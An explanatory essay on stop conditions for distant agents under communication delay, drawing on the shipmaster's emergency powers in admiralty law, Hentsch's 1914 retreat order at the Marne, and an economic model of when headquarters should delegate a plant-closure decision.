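# Telling a distant agent when to stop: fallback triggers under communication delay

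## A stop order that has to be given in advance

A fallback trigger is a condition under which a distant agent must stop or withdraw without waiting for a new order. People set these conditions when they delegate a task and expect that they may be unable to call it off in time, because news of trouble takes hours or days to reach them and their reply takes as long to travel back. Generals have written them for officers riding out of contact, investors leave them with brokers, lenders put them into loan agreements, and engineers build them into spacecraft. Whoever writes one must decide when the agent should stop before knowing what will happen, and the wording usually does not cover every case. Fallback triggers are studied mainly in decision theory and game theory, though shipping law has an unusually long record of agents who had to act alone.

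### The shipmaster's power to sell

In about 1800, a storm might drive a merchant ship into a foreign port with seawater in the hold and the cargo beginning to rot. The merchants who own the cargo are several weeks away by letter. The ship's master is obliged by contract to carry the goods to their destination and has no right to sell them. Whether he sails on or writes home and waits, the goods may be worthless by the time he arrives or gets an answer.

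English and American courts allowed a ship's master to act as the cargo owner's agent in an emergency, under a doctrine called agency of necessity. He could sell or pledge goods he was otherwise only supposed to carry, provided that the need was real, he could not practicably consult the owner in time, and he acted in good faith.

The leading authority is *The Gratitudine*, which Sir William Scott decided in the English admiralty court in 1801. The New York Court of Chancery reviewed its reasoning in *Searle v. Scovell* (1819), a dispute about a damaged ship that had reached Fayal, in the Azores, and could go no further. Her master had hired a second ship to take the surviving goods to New York, and their owner objected to the higher freight. The chancellor held that it was chargeable to the cargo. He explained that a master ordinarily has no authority over the cargo beyond keeping and carrying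 it, but in "instant, and unforeseen, and unprovided for necessity" the law makes him an agent. He may then move the goods to another ship or leave them where they are. He may also pledge the whole cargo to pay for repairs, or sell part of it, with no fixed limit on how much. The answer to the worry that masters would abuse this power was that they already had others just as open to abuse, such as throwing cargo overboard in a storm.

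The chancellor also thought it probably settled that a master could not end the venture by selling the cargo, even where a sale would have served the owner best. The early power was largely a power to continue the voyage by other means. Later judges did accept the sale of perishable or damaged goods that could travel no further, which made the definition of necessity important. The Privy Council, in *Australasian Steam Navigation Co v Morse* (1872), called a course necessary, in a mercantile sense, if "to the judgment of a wise and prudent man" it was apparently the best for the people whose interests were at stake. The word "apparently" ties the test to what the master could see in port, so a sensible sale does not become wrongful because the market later rises.

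A year later the Privy Council went further in *Cargo ex Argos*. The *Argos* had brought petroleum to Le Havre late in the Franco-Prussian War, when munitions filled the port and the authorities forbade anyone to land inflammable goods. Nobody came to collect the petroleum. The master waited as long as the authorities would let him, then carried it back to London, and the shippers had to pay for the return voyage. The judges held that in such an emergency a master has a duty, as well as a power, to act for the safety of the cargo. They added that he would have had no such authority if he could have obtained instructions.

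Faster mail and the telegraph made that last condition matter more in practice. When the schooner *Othello* put into St Thomas, in the Caribbean, in December 1865, a letter with the news reached New York sixteen days later. Drake, chief justice of the United States Court of Claims, cited this as evidence of how quick and easy communication was. As late as 1875, *The Eureka*, decided in the District of Massachusetts, left open whether American law required a master to write to his owners at all before pledging the ship. Four years later, in *The Julia Blake* (1879), the Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York held that a master could not pledge cargo without first contacting its owner wherever that was practicable. He had to tell the owner that he needed to pledge the goods, not just that he needed money. By 1885 the Eastern District of New York, in *The Giulio*, treated a master's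 pledge of ship and freight at Tarragona as void. The master could have reached the owner by telegraph, or by letter in five days, and the two were in fact corresponding, but he had never mentioned the loan.

The doctrine survived these decisions but applied in fewer cases. A master now had to show that no message could have reached his owners in time, whereas before it had been enough that they were in another country.

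### Overseer, agent and silence

The cargo owner is the *overseer*, the person or body that delegates the task and bears the result. Economists and lawyers say "principal". The master is the *agent*, who carries out the task on the overseer's behalf. An agent can also be an organisation or a machine. *Lag* is the time from an event at the agent's end until an order responding to it takes effect there. The *trigger* is the condition on which the agent is to stop or withdraw, which for the master was the necessity that a prudent man would recognise. The *fallback* is what the agent is to do when no timely order can reach it, which for the master was to sell, pledge or forward the goods.

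Shipping law is peculiar because cargo owners had usually written no such instruction, and judges supplied it for them. In *Ross v. The Active* (1808), the Circuit Court for the District of Pennsylvania suggested that the master's power might rest on a tacit agreement by the cargo owner, who had as much interest in the voyage as the shipowner. On that view, the court was reconstructing a stop order that the cargo owner would have given in advance had he thought of it.

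The remaining term is *default on silence*, the order an agent must infer when no message arrives. In *Astsrup v. Lewy* (1884), a New York federal case, Brown had to decide whether to uphold a sale of cargo made after the shipper had reportedly not replied. A bark carrying iron rails and rags from Libau, on the Baltic, to New York had sprung a leak in a gale and put into Cowes, on the Isle of Wight. Some of the bales were smouldering when they were unloaded. The ship stayed there for several weeks, and Libau was three days away by post and within twenty-four hours by telegraph. Brown had no doubt that the master was obliged to consult the shipper before selling, but he still upheld the sale. The consul at Cowes had testified that his firm and the captain did contact the shipper and received no answer or directions. In more than a year, the shipper's side had produced no evidence that the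 message failed to arrive or came too late.

So if the master warned the overseer and got no reply, he was free to sell. That seems the right reading for smouldering rags, since they would have burned while he waited for an answer. It is less obviously right for goods that keep. An unanswered letter may mean that the overseer agrees, but it may also mean that the letter went astray, or that he is ill or doesn't want to share the blame.

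### Three parts of lag

Lag can be divided into three parts. First, the agent's report travels to the overseer. Second, the overseer reads it and decides, and the order travels back. Third, the agent takes time to halt. The news from the *Othello* took sixteen days to reach New York. At the same pace, an answer would have reached St Thomas more than a month after the ship did, and people there would still have needed time to carry it out.

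The telegraph shortened the two journeys but not the time it took to halt. An auction of damaged goods still needed surveyors, advertisements and buyers. In *Burns Philp and Company Limited v. Gillespie Brothers Proprietary Limited* (1947), the High Court of Australia dealt with a voyage that was slow to halt even after the agent had decided to stop. The steamer *Mangola*, carrying flour for Singapore, was at Batavia (now Jakarta) when the Japanese took Singapore on 15 February 1942. On the 19th her master decided to give up the voyage, and the navy told him to leave by convoy the next afternoon. He needed water first. The pilot came late, the ship was not alongside until a quarter to two, the pressure in the hoses was low, and the convoy was due out at three. He sailed alone on the 21st. None of the two days between his decision and his departure was due to messages home.

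If the agent decides when to stop, no time is lost sending a report to the overseer and waiting for an order to come back, so the only delay is the time it takes to stop. That is the whole advantage of instructing the agent in advance, but the overseer must then rely on the agent's observations and motives. A shipmaster's motives were mixed from the start, because the shipowner, not the cargo owner, had hired him. In *The Julia Blake*, which reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1883, the master faced a real emergency but chose a remedy that favoured the ship. The Court found that he had pledged the cargo to pay for repairs, though it would have cost the cargo's owner far less to reclaim the goods and forward them by another vessel.

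### Stopping too soon and stopping too late

An agent with a trigger can go wrong in two ways. A *false stop* is a halt that the overseer would not have wanted, given full information. An *overrun* is loss beyond the tolerated level because the agent halted too late. Both are judged by what an overseer on the spot would have wanted, and the courts used the same standard. *Searle v. Scovell* quotes the French jurist Emerigon for the principle that a ship's master must do what the owners would presumably do if they were present.

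Suppose the owner of the rags had written an instruction before the ship left Libau. If he had told the master to sell as soon as any bale felt warm, the master would have sold nearly every cargo that was going to be ruined, but also many that would have cooled once the crew opened the hatches and aired the hold. If he had told him to sell only when bales began to smoulder, the master would have sold hardly any sound cargo, but would have had very little worth buying by the time he came to market. Warmth is an imperfect sign of rot, and so is any other sign a master can check in port. Moving the trigger from warm towards smouldering means fewer needless sales but more late ones, and no trigger avoids both.

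A delay in carrying out the stop makes the trade-off worse. If a sale takes a week to arrange and the rags lose value all that week, the master has to start a week before the damage reaches the owner's limit. He then has to act on earlier, weaker evidence, which leads to more false stops. One can calculate how far the trigger has to move from figures for the length of the delay, the speed of the damage and the quality of the evidence.

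Better evidence reduces both errors, which is one good reason to call in surveyors, as the ship's people did at Cowes. A shorter lag also reduces both. An overseer can make a false stop less harmful by choosing a milder fallback. For example, a master can reload doubtful goods that were put in a warehouse, but not goods that were sold at auction.

Some of these errors are harder to detect afterwards than others. Ruined goods can be inspected, but recognizing a false stop requires a comparison with a voyage that never took place. Even the price of a sale is hard to judge in retrospect. One buyer at Cowes soon resold his lot at a profit, but Brown did not think this was enough to prove that the goods had been sold too cheaply.

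### What the instruction leaves out

A fuller instruction is the obvious remedy for these troubles, and the *Mangola*'s papers illustrate its limits. The flour travelled under bills of lading (the carrier's receipts, which also set out the terms of carriage) dated 11 December 1941, a few days after the war with Japan began. The printed form already had long clauses on war, blockade and government orders. Someone had gummed on slips of paper with four more conditions, one of which let the shipowner abandon the voyage without liability for loss. None of them covered who should pay for bringing the flour home from an abandoned voyage, and the parties were still arguing about £795 of freight in 1947.

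The judges disagreed about whether the papers had a gap. Two judges in the lower court, in New South Wales, read the clauses as covering what had happened at Batavia and giving no right to freight for the return. A third judge there, and Chief Justice Latham in the High Court, thought the clauses applied only to a voyage still heading for its destination. Latham would have allowed the claim, following *Cargo ex Argos*. The other four High Court judges rejected it because the master had run for Australia to save the ship and cargo together, rather than to preserve the flour.

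Economists call an agreement of this kind an *incomplete contract* because it does not say what to do in every situation that may arise. Some gaps exist because nobody foresaw the situation, but these drafters had war in mind and still did not provide for the costs of a retreat. Writing terms also costs money. The *Mangola* carried goods for more than a hundred consignees, and bargaining with each shipper over an event that would probably never occur could easily have cost more than the event itself. This is a reason to use a printed form, even though it will not fit any party's needs exactly.

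Even with perfect foresight and unlimited time, a drafter may have to use a trigger that depends on a fact nobody can verify, such as whether the agent could have reached the owners. At Batavia the navy had forbidden the use of the ship's radio, and an officer wrongly told the master that the services had taken over all communications and would accept no private messages. Chief Justice Jordan of New South Wales considered the same few days in two suits over goods from the voyage, and came to nearly opposite views of what the master could have done. In the earlier suit, he held that with more diligence the master would have obtained instructions. In the flour case, with fuller evidence, he called it ludicrous to suggest that the master should have put off running for shelter until he heard from the owners.

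These difficulties affect how one words a trigger, which can be a rule or a standard. A *rule* is fixed in advance in terms anyone can check, such as a number or a date, as in "sell if no answer comes within ten days of your letter." A *standard* is left to judgment when the time comes, as in "sell when a prudent man would." Most of the work behind a rule falls on its writer, who has to guess which number will suit future circumstances. The agent then has little to argue about, but he must sell on the eleventh day even if the answer is in a mailbag just outside the harbour. A standard leaves more of the work until later and can fit events that nobody predicted, but it gives a self-interested agent room to claim that the sale he wanted was necessary, and it exposes an honest one to being judged in hindsight.

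The courts chose a standard for shipmasters. The U.S. Supreme Court treated necessity as a question of fact for each case, which put much of the burden of that vagueness on outsiders. Anyone who lent money against a cargo had to inquire into the circumstances and judge, at his own risk, whether the owner would have done the same if present. The duty to consult first also requires a judgment about how much trouble makes consultation impracticable, though it looks more like a rule. Parties who could write a rule sometimes prefer vague wording, and they can have good reasons.

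### Four questions for any fallback trigger

Stop instructions from very different settings can be compared by asking the same questions about each. One question is what the agent can observe. The master at Cowes could feel the heat of a bale and count the days since his letter, but he could not see the price of rags in New York, so a trigger based on that price would have been useless to him.

Another question is who judges whether the condition for stopping has been met. At Cowes, the surveyors condemned the rags, the master acted on their finding, and a judge across the Atlantic reviewed the matter years later with different evidence. An agent who expects such a review may well stop at a different time from one who does not.

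It also matters what silence means and whether both ends understand it the same way. A shipper who believes his goods will stay in the hold until he replies has no reason to hurry.

The stop order also has to specify what stopping consists of, because the agent may not be able to reach a state in which nothing more can go wrong. The petroleum in the *Argos* could not be landed at Le Havre or stay in the harbour, so for her master stopping meant another voyage across the Channel with the same flammable cargo.

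## The order to retreat at the Marne, September 1914

On 8 September 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch by car to the German armies in France with only spoken instructions about a possible retreat. The next day Hentsch ordered the army nearest Paris to break off its battle and retreat. Officers and historians have disagreed ever since about whether he had the authority to do so. Moltke, like a distant cargo owner, was out of reach, but he had foreseen the emergency and could have given Hentsch a written order before Hentsch left.

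### Armies out of reach

Germany had sent seven armies west in August to defeat France quickly before turning on Russia. By early September the First Army, under Alexander von Kluck, and the Second, under Karl von Bülow, stood at the western end of the line, close to Paris. Then the French commander, Joseph Joffre, counter-attacked. Kluck moved corps to the river Ourcq to meet a new French army coming out of Paris. This opened a gap of about fifty kilometres between his army and Bülow's, and the British Expeditionary Force was marching slowly into it.

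Moltke followed all this from Luxembourg. The British official historian J. E. Edmonds wrote in *The Hentsch Inquiry* (1922, reprinted 2024) that Moltke's headquarters was more than 150 miles from the First Army and that wireless messages took eight or even twelve hours to get through. *The Auftragstaktik Problem*, an essay on German command in 1914, gives delays of up to 24 hours. Headquarters had a single Morse transmitter for all seven armies, and signals from the Eiffel Tower usually drowned it out. The First and Second armies could not reliably reach each other by radio either.

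On the morning of the 8th, Moltke had heard nothing from Kluck or Bülow for two days. He feared that the enemy was already in the First Army's rear, but silence from an army in battle was normal under German doctrine. *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I* (Sonnenberger, 2014), a study by a German officer, notes that the command manual of 1910 relieved fighting units of the duty to keep information flowing, and that higher headquarters had to send liaison officers to fetch it. Moltke therefore could not tell from the silence whether his armies were winning, losing or merely busy, and he sent Hentsch to find out.

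### Hentsch's journey

Holger Herwig's *The Marne, 1914* (2009) gives the fullest account of the trip. Herwig pieced it together from diary extracts and officers' statements that became available only after East Germany collapsed in 1990. The timetable below is his.

| Time | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September, 10 am | Luxembourg | Hentsch leaves with two captains, König and Koeppen |
| 1 pm | Varennes, Fifth Army | He hears of an attack planned for the next day |
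| 3:15 pm | Courtisols, Fourth Army | He telephones Luxembourg that there is no urgency |
| Until 5:45 pm | Châlons, Third Army | He radios that the army's situation is entirely favourable |
| 6:45 pm | Montmort, Second Army | He confers with Bülow and stays the night |
| 9 September, 6 am | Montmort | He leaves for the First Army |
| 9:02 am | Montmort | Bülow announces the Second Army's retreat |
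| 11:30 am | Mareuil, First Army | He orders the First Army to retreat |
| 1 pm | Mareuil | He leaves; Kluck issues the orders fifteen minutes later |
| 10 September, 12:40 pm | Luxembourg | He reports to Moltke |

Hentsch himself put his arrival at Mareuil at about midday. On either timing, he took more than 25 hours to reach the army that worried Moltke most, no faster than the slowest wireless messages. Part of the delay was his own choice. He visited all five armies instead of driving straight to the right wing, and he stopped overnight at Montmort, which he never explained.

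The last leg was eighty kilometres and took five and a half hours. Hentsch met supply columns and wounded cavalrymen hurrying away from the front, forced his way through a panicking town, and turned back at one village because someone told him, wrongly, that British cavalry was near. German reservists fired on his car. This gave him some evidence about the battle, but it came from the rear, where people knew less than the men fighting.

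Hentsch's messages to Moltke cannot have helped him much. At 9:30 p.m. on 8 September, Hentsch reported that the Second Army's situation was serious but not desperate. Moltke had no number or map reference to go with those words, and experiments have since shown that people interpret such words differently.

### The river as a trigger

At Montmort, Bülow described his army's position as extremely serious and blamed Kluck for it. Either he or his operations officer, Matthes, said that a month of marching and fighting had reduced the Second Army to *Schlacke* (cinders). Hentsch answered that the First Army would have to pull back from the Ourcq and that he had full power to order it. Bülow objected that the enemy had not yet broken through. While they talked, they learned by telephone that a French corps had pierced Bülow's line near Montmirail, and he pulled his right wing back fifteen to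 twenty kilometres.

According to Herwig, everyone at the meeting then agreed that the last possible moment to order a general retreat would be when major Allied forces crossed the Marne. Nobody took minutes, so the evidence for this agreement is what the participants wrote or remembered later. The condition had merits as a trigger. The river was on everyone's map, airmen could see troops on its banks, and a crossing had a clear military meaning, since an enemy on the far side could turn against the flank of either German army. The only part that left much to judgment was whether the forces crossing were "major".

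Bülow applied the trigger early. On the morning of the 9th, a reconnaissance pilot reported five enemy columns marching north toward the Marne between Montmirail and La Ferté, and Bülow ordered the retreat without waiting to hear that they had crossed. His decision is defensible because an army takes hours to disengage, and a commander who waits for the crossing itself may have no time left to use the warning. Most of the British force was over the river by that evening, so the pilot's report was a good predictor of the crossing. Historians are still divided on whether the crossing was a good predictor of defeat. In his memoir, Bülow changed the sequence, writing that numerous columns had already crossed early on the 9th.

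He also left another condition unresolved. In the château garden that morning, Hentsch and Bülow's chief of staff had agreed that the Second Army could hold its position if Kluck broke off his battle and closed up beside it. Hentsch was on his way to arrange this when Bülow gave his order. Bülow did not first try to reach Kluck or Moltke by telegraph, rider, car or aircraft, though four trains of telephone equipment stood idle nearby at Dormans. Soon afterwards he learned that Kluck was drawing back his left flank and concluded, wrongly, that Hentsch had ordered the First Army to withdraw. Each staff took the other's movement as a reason for its own. At Mareuil, Hentsch remembered, Kluck's chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, said in the village street that if the Second Army went back, the First could not stay.

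Kuhl still argued that the First Army's right wing was about to turn the French flank and that the slow-moving British did not worry him. Hentsch replied that the enemy had thrown the Second Army back and that all the armies had to retreat, and he drew the lines in charcoal on Kuhl's map. Kuhl objected that his attack needed a chance to succeed and that his troops were too exhausted and disorganised to withdraw. Hentsch then repeated the remark about cinders and invoked his full powers. Kluck was at his command post two or three hundred metres away, and neither man sent for him.

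### What had Moltke authorised?

Hentsch's report of 15 September 1914, written within a week of his mission, is the only contemporary document about it. In the passage Edmonds quotes, Hentsch wrote that he was to order, "in case of necessity", a retreat of the whole army to a line from Sainte-Menehould through Reims and Fismes to Soissons, and that he had express power to issue orders in the name of the supreme command.

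Hentsch's report is early and specific, but he had a motive to protect himself. On the drive out, he told Captain König that he regretted having no written orders and expected to become the scapegoat. König also testified that Hentsch described his powers in the same terms during the drive, before he had visited any of the armies, so he did not invent them afterwards to excuse what he had done. He may still have misunderstood Moltke. Their last conversation was private, and neither man made a note of it.

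The narrower version comes from an official inquiry that Hentsch requested in 1914. Erich Ludendorff, by then effectively joint head of the army, signed its finding on 24 May 1917. According to the finding, Moltke told Hentsch to tour the armies and bring back a clear picture. If retreats had already begun on the right wing, Hentsch was to direct them so that the gap closed, with the First Army going towards Soissons if possible. He could give binding orders only in that case. The inquiry cleared him because Bülow had independently decided to retreat, which met the condition.

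The inquiry reached this finding two and a half years after the event and could not question Moltke, who had died in June 1916. Kuhl told it that Hentsch had not exceeded his authority. Kuhl had opposed the order, but he had also obeyed it, so he had an interest in saying that it was authorized. Gerhard Tappen, Moltke's chief of operations, later wrote that the discussion before Hentsch left had stressed the need to hold out, but he did not claim that this was part of the instructions. Kluck (1920), in memoirs excerpted as *Alexander von Kluck on the First Battle of the Marne, September 1914*, insisted that the supreme command had imposed the retreat on him, which shifted the blame away from himself. Herwig weighed these accounts and thinks that Moltke most likely did give Hentsch power to start a general withdrawal if the First Army's plight made it necessary. That seems the better reading,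 though only because the evidence for it is older.

Under either version, Hentsch could lawfully give orders at Mareuil, since Bülow had announced his retreat more than two hours before. The difference between the versions matters for the previous evening, when Hentsch told Bülow that he had the power to order Kluck back. No general retreat had begun. If Hentsch's power depended on a retreat already in progress, he did not yet have it, and by claiming it he may have encouraged Bülow to begin the retreat that would give it to him. A trigger does little to restrain an agent who can influence whether it is met. The inquiry avoided this problem by treating the decision to retreat as wholly Bülow's own. It is also unclear when a "rearward movement" begins. Bülow had swung back his right wing during the meeting, and Hentsch could have argued that this was enough.

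Moltke acted in the name of Kaiser Wilhelm II, the formal supreme commander. In Luxembourg on the 9th, Moltke himself recommended a withdrawal along the whole front, and the Kaiser refused. No message could reach Hentsch, so he could not know about the refusal. That same day he ordered a retreat, using authority that Moltke may well have given him on the 8th.

### Mission-type command and the chief's representative

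German officers used the term *Auftragstaktik* for telling a subordinate what to achieve and letting him choose how. English-speaking armies call this mission command, and call the statement of purpose the commander's intent. Clemens Spohn explained the reasoning in a 1907 article, translated in Tactical Notebook's *Commander's Intent*, and advised officers to write each order as if the messenger carrying a correction would never arrive.

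Spohn's example is a regiment that runs into the enemy on the march. Its commander is judging the ground ahead from a distance. If he orders the troops in front to occupy Hill X and open fire from there, the hill may turn out to be 1,500 metres from the enemy, where the men will waste their ammunition, or within effective rifle range, where they will have to attack or run. The order "The advance guard will delay the enemy" works in both cases, because the officer on the spot can pick his own ground. He also knows not to start a full-scale attack.

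The infantry manual of 1906, which Sonnenberger quotes, not only allowed but required a subordinate to depart from an order when events had overtaken it or when the man who gave it could not see the circumstances. The subordinate then had to report what he had done and bear full responsibility for it. Failing to act counted as a worse fault than choosing the wrong action, but the manual also warned against arbitrary decisions that ignored the whole.

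This doctrine fits Kluck or Bülow better than Hentsch, who commanded no troops. His standing came from a different custom. Edmonds explains that in the war of 1870–71, liaison officers from headquarters knew the chief's wishes, or were supposed to, and could give orders in his name. Hentsch had already acted this way on 5 September, when he took the First Army an order to turn and face Paris and told Kuhl there was no need to hurry. Moltke chose him again three days later, so Hentsch evidently still had his chief's confidence.

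In August, however, Moltke had sent a series of staff officers to Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded the Sixth Army in Lorraine, with talking points but no authority to direct his operations. The Kaiser even warned one of them, Wilhelm von Dommes, not to let his suggestions sound like orders. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4*, an essay on command in 1914, recounts that Dommes urged Rupprecht to keep retreating to draw the French into a trap, and Rupprecht attacked instead. An army staff that received an emissary from Luxembourg therefore could not tell from custom alone whether he was bringing advice or a command, and had to take his word for it.

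Hentsch's presence also weakened Kuhl's right to disobey. The 1906 regulation justified departing from an order when its author was too far away to see the facts, but Moltke's representative was standing in the operations room. Herwig argues that Kluck and Kuhl should still have refused and demanded written orders from Moltke or the Kaiser. The request and reply would have taken two days, which he considers an advantage because the battle on the Ourcq would have continued. The demand would have made fighting on the default, which was a good one only if the First Army could survive two more days with the British approaching its rear.

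### Joffre in person

Joffre had faced a reluctant army commander less than two weeks earlier and, like Moltke, first sent a colonel. On 28 August he ordered Charles Lanrezac, commander of the French Fifth Army, to counter-attack near Guise and Saint-Quentin. Lanrezac refused because he believed that three German armies were closing on him and that the British could not cover his left. The colonel went to explain Joffre's intentions, and Lanrezac refused again. The next day Joffre drove about 189 kilometres to the Fifth Army's headquarters, prepared to dismiss Lanrezac on the spot, and Lanrezac attacked. The French lost the battle, but they interrupted the German advance and gained time to assemble the new army outside Paris. On 5 September Joffre also visited the British commander, Sir John French, at Melun. A 1921 newspaper account preserved in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive,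 describes him begging for British help in the coming battle, which he could not order.

*The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4* faults Moltke for this, who had no personal contact with his army commanders between 2 August and 11 September. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 3* adds that he should have explained his purpose on 4 September, when he changed the whole plan of campaign by radio. If his commanders had understood it then, they could have acted on it four days later.

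The comparison is a little unfair to Moltke. He was ill and farther from his right wing, 331 kilometres from the First Army according to the first essay. Joffre also had a deputy who could run headquarters while he travelled. Joffre knew what he wanted from Lanrezac and mainly had to get him to do it. Moltke did not know what was happening, and a day on the road would have cut him off from his other armies. *The Auftragstaktik Problem* suggests an intermediate commander for several armies, with a headquarters halfway to the front, which might have suited Moltke better. Still, if he had gone to Mareuil himself, nobody would have had to guess at his instructions.

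### Was the retreat right?

The inquiry of 1917 expressly left this question to later historians. Herwig thinks the retreat was a mistake. No major breakthrough had occurred, Kluck was gathering his corps to crush the French on the Ourcq, and a fresh brigade from Brussels was about to strike their flank. In Herwig's view, the Second Army needed only to close up its front and stand on the Marne. He holds Bülow responsible for starting the retreat and Hentsch for forcing it on the First Army. But he rejects the old claim that Germany had the war won until Hentsch arrived, and his own figures show that the Germans were badly outnumbered, by 41 infantry divisions to 23 on that wing and by four to one on Bülow's right.

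Edmonds came to the opposite conclusion. He thought Bülow and Hentsch had saved the German army from something worse, with both its flanks enveloped, its ammunition nearly gone and no reinforcements due until the 13th. He doubted Kluck's claim that victory was imminent, because Kluck had ordered his left wing back before Hentsch arrived and part of his right could not advance. Hentsch recalled asking Kuhl whether the First Army, if it won that day, could send its whole force to help Bülow the next day. Kuhl said his troops were in no state to do so.

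That answer is strong evidence against Herwig's case, if Hentsch reported it accurately. A victory on the Ourcq that left the gap open might not have saved either army. Edmonds was also biased, as a British general describing the effect of a British advance. In a foreword to the German edition of Herwig's book, *Marne 1914* (2016), Hans-Hubertus Mack, then head of the German armed forces' centre for military history, calls it one-sided to blame the defeat on Moltke and Hentsch. He also points to poor communications, supply problems and skilful French manoeuvre. None of this proves that the retreat was correct, because nobody can know how a battle on the 10th would have gone.

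### What a written order could have settled

A written trigger would certainly have prevented part of the dispute, but not all of it. It could have stated in one sentence whether Hentsch might start a retreat or only direct one, and Kuhl could have asked to see it. But the two accounts of his powers depend on the words "necessity" and "initiated", which would have been just as open to argument on paper. The *Mangola*'s papers were in writing too. A text also would not have quietened the generals who believed that they had been about to win, because their main objection was that the retreat was unnecessary.

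The trigger agreed at Montmort needed no local knowledge. Moltke knew about the gap, that the British were entering it, and where the Marne was. This counts against the opposite reading, that nobody in Luxembourg could have written a trigger that fitted the facts and Moltke was therefore right to rely on judgment at the front. His ignorance on the 8th does support that reading, because an order based on his worst fear, that the enemy was already behind the First Army, would have been wrong by the time it arrived.

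Hentsch's judgment also depended less on what he learned at the front than this reading assumes. While still at Montmort, where nobody had received a report from the First Army, he declared that it could not hold out. Herwig believes he was already convinced of the need to retreat when he left Luxembourg. When Kuhl gave him newer and more hopeful news, he did not change his mind. According to the First Army's war diary, he said his instructions would stand whatever further information came in, though he disputed parts of that entry. Economists have formally worked out when an overseer gains by leaving such a decision to the agent, and one requirement is that the agent uses what he learns on the spot.

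Spohn's advice suggests that Moltke, with what he knew, could have ordered the First and Second armies to stay joined and to retreat as far as that required. The order would have suited several possible situations at the front and given Kuhl a stated purpose on which to base his arguments. It would also have forced Moltke to decide whether closing the gap mattered more than winning on the Ourcq. Kuhl and Hentsch disagreed about that, and they had to settle it in a village near the front without knowing what Moltke would have chosen.

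## Closing a distant plant: who should hold the decision

Kluck wanted to fight on when Hentsch told him to retreat. An agent with a *late bias* prefers to go on longer than the overseer would wish. The manager of a failing factory may well have this bias. In *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016) considered a chief executive who must choose when to shut a plant in a struggling region. The local manager knows more about the plant, but closure would force him to relocate. The chief executive can keep the decision and ask the manager's advice, or let the manager decide. Grenadier and colleagues found that the chief executive never does better by letting the manager decide when to close the plant, even though the manager will advise closing later than the chief executive would have liked.

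### What each side wants

The closure version of the model is in their *Online Appendix for Timing Decisions in Organizations*. Headquarters and the manager both see X, the present value of the cash the plant would earn if it stayed open for good. X rises and falls unpredictably. Closing the plant means giving up X in return for a salvage value, θI. Both sides know I, but only the manager knows θ, which headquarters thinks is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. He knows it from the start and learns nothing more about it later. If the plant closes when its value is X, the payoffs are:

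- headquarters: θI − X
- manager: θ(I + b) − X

The number b is the manager's bias. A negative b is a personal cost of closing, which gives him a late bias.

Neither side wants to close as soon as X drops below the salvage value, because closure is permanent and X might recover. Each would wait until X had fallen to a fixed fraction of what closure is worth to it:

- headquarters would close at X = k/(k + 1) × θI
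- the manager would close at X = k/(k + 1) × θ(I + b)

Here −k is the negative solution of ½σ²z(z − 1) + αz − r = 0, where α is the growth rate of X, σ is its volatility and r is the discount rate.

Some invented figures show what the bias costs. Suppose X shrinks by 2% a year on average, with a volatility of 10% and a discount rate of 12%. Then k is 3 and the fraction is three-quarters. Let I be $100 million, θ be 0.8 and b be −$20 million. The salvage value is $80 million, so headquarters would close when X reached $60 million, while the manager would wait until it reached $48 million. When X reaches $60 million, closing brings in $80 million. Keeping the plant open until X falls to $48 million is worth about $76.4 million, so the manager's bias costs headquarters $3.6 million.

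### Full information, too late

Suppose the manager recommends staying open until X reaches $48 million and then recommends closure. Headquarters can infer that the salvage value is $80 million, because only at that value would he want to close at that point. It now knows everything he knows, including that it should have closed when X was $60 million. Waiting longer would make things worse, so it closes immediately. The manager gets the closing date he wanted, so he has no reason to lie.

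Headquarters follows the plant manager's advice, though it never promised to, because it has no better option by the time he gives it. Grenadier and colleagues therefore describe the passage of time as a commitment device.

Headquarters must also be willing to wait for the manager's advice, since it could close the plant at any moment on its own best guess. In the appendix, waiting is worthwhile as long as the manager's bias is less than half of I. With the figures above, an uninformed headquarters would assume an average salvage value of $50 million and close at $37.5 million. If the plant had the highest possible salvage value, the manager would recommend closure well before that, at $60 million, so headquarters does better to wait. If his bias were more than half of I, he would not yet have recommended closure at $37.5 million even with the highest salvage value, and headquarters would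 do better to act on its guess.

Headquarters can also stop waiting for the manager for another reason. Suppose it knows that the salvage value is at least $30 million. It treats the manager's silence as a reason to keep the plant open until X falls to $30 million. If he has still not recommended closure by then, the salvage value must lie between $30 million and $50 million. What he could still reveal is no longer worth the delay, so headquarters closes the plant without hearing from him.

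Grenadier and colleagues also considered a case where headquarters discovers θ for itself at some random date, as it might through an audit. Headquarters may then act at the right time. The manager also recommends action sooner than he otherwise would, because he gains less by holding back when headquarters may find out anyway.

### Why launches are different

The simplest example in the paper drops X altogether. The best date lies somewhere between year 1 and year 2, and only the manager knows where. Each side's loss is the square of the gap, in years, between the actual date and the one it prefers. The manager prefers a date one-eighth of a year, or about six and a half weeks, later than headquarters does. The paper presents this as an investment, but the sums are the same for a closure. The payoffs imply these average losses for headquarters:

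| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Headquarters decides with no report | 0.083 |
| Headquarters decides after a single report at the start | 0.036 |
| The manager decides, with no limit | 0.016 |
| Headquarters decides, and the manager can report at any time | 0.013 |

If the manager reports once, at the start, he can credibly say only whether the best closing date falls before or after 1¾. If he were more precise, headquarters would use the information to close earlier than he wants. If he can report at any time, headquarters follows his recommendation up to 1⅞ and closes then if he has said nothing. This arrangement is better than giving him the decision outright only because of that final date.

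Now suppose the decision is when to launch a product, and the product manager is an empire-builder who wants to launch six and a half weeks early. If he recommends a launch at the moment he prefers, headquarters can work out the right date, which is still ahead, and wait for it. This gives him a reason to distort his recommendation, so headquarters can no longer rely on precise advice. Grenadier and colleagues show that, in their main model, repeated reports are then no better than a single one. If headquarters lets the manager decide, its only loss comes from his bias. In the example, that loss is 0.016, compared with 0.036 when headquarters relies on a single report. Delegation is therefore better when the bias is small, but headquarters does better to keep control when it is large.

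The 2015 working paper concluded that it is never optimal to delegate plant closures but may be optimal to delegate product launches. It would be more exact to say that delegating a closure is never better than keeping the decision, because the two arrangements tie when the salvage value could be as low as zero. More importantly for a distant agent, headquarters can give the manager the decision at the start and take it back when X reaches a set threshold, much as lenders gain control when a borrower breaches a covenant. For a late-biased manager, this does exactly as well as keeping the decision and listening to him.

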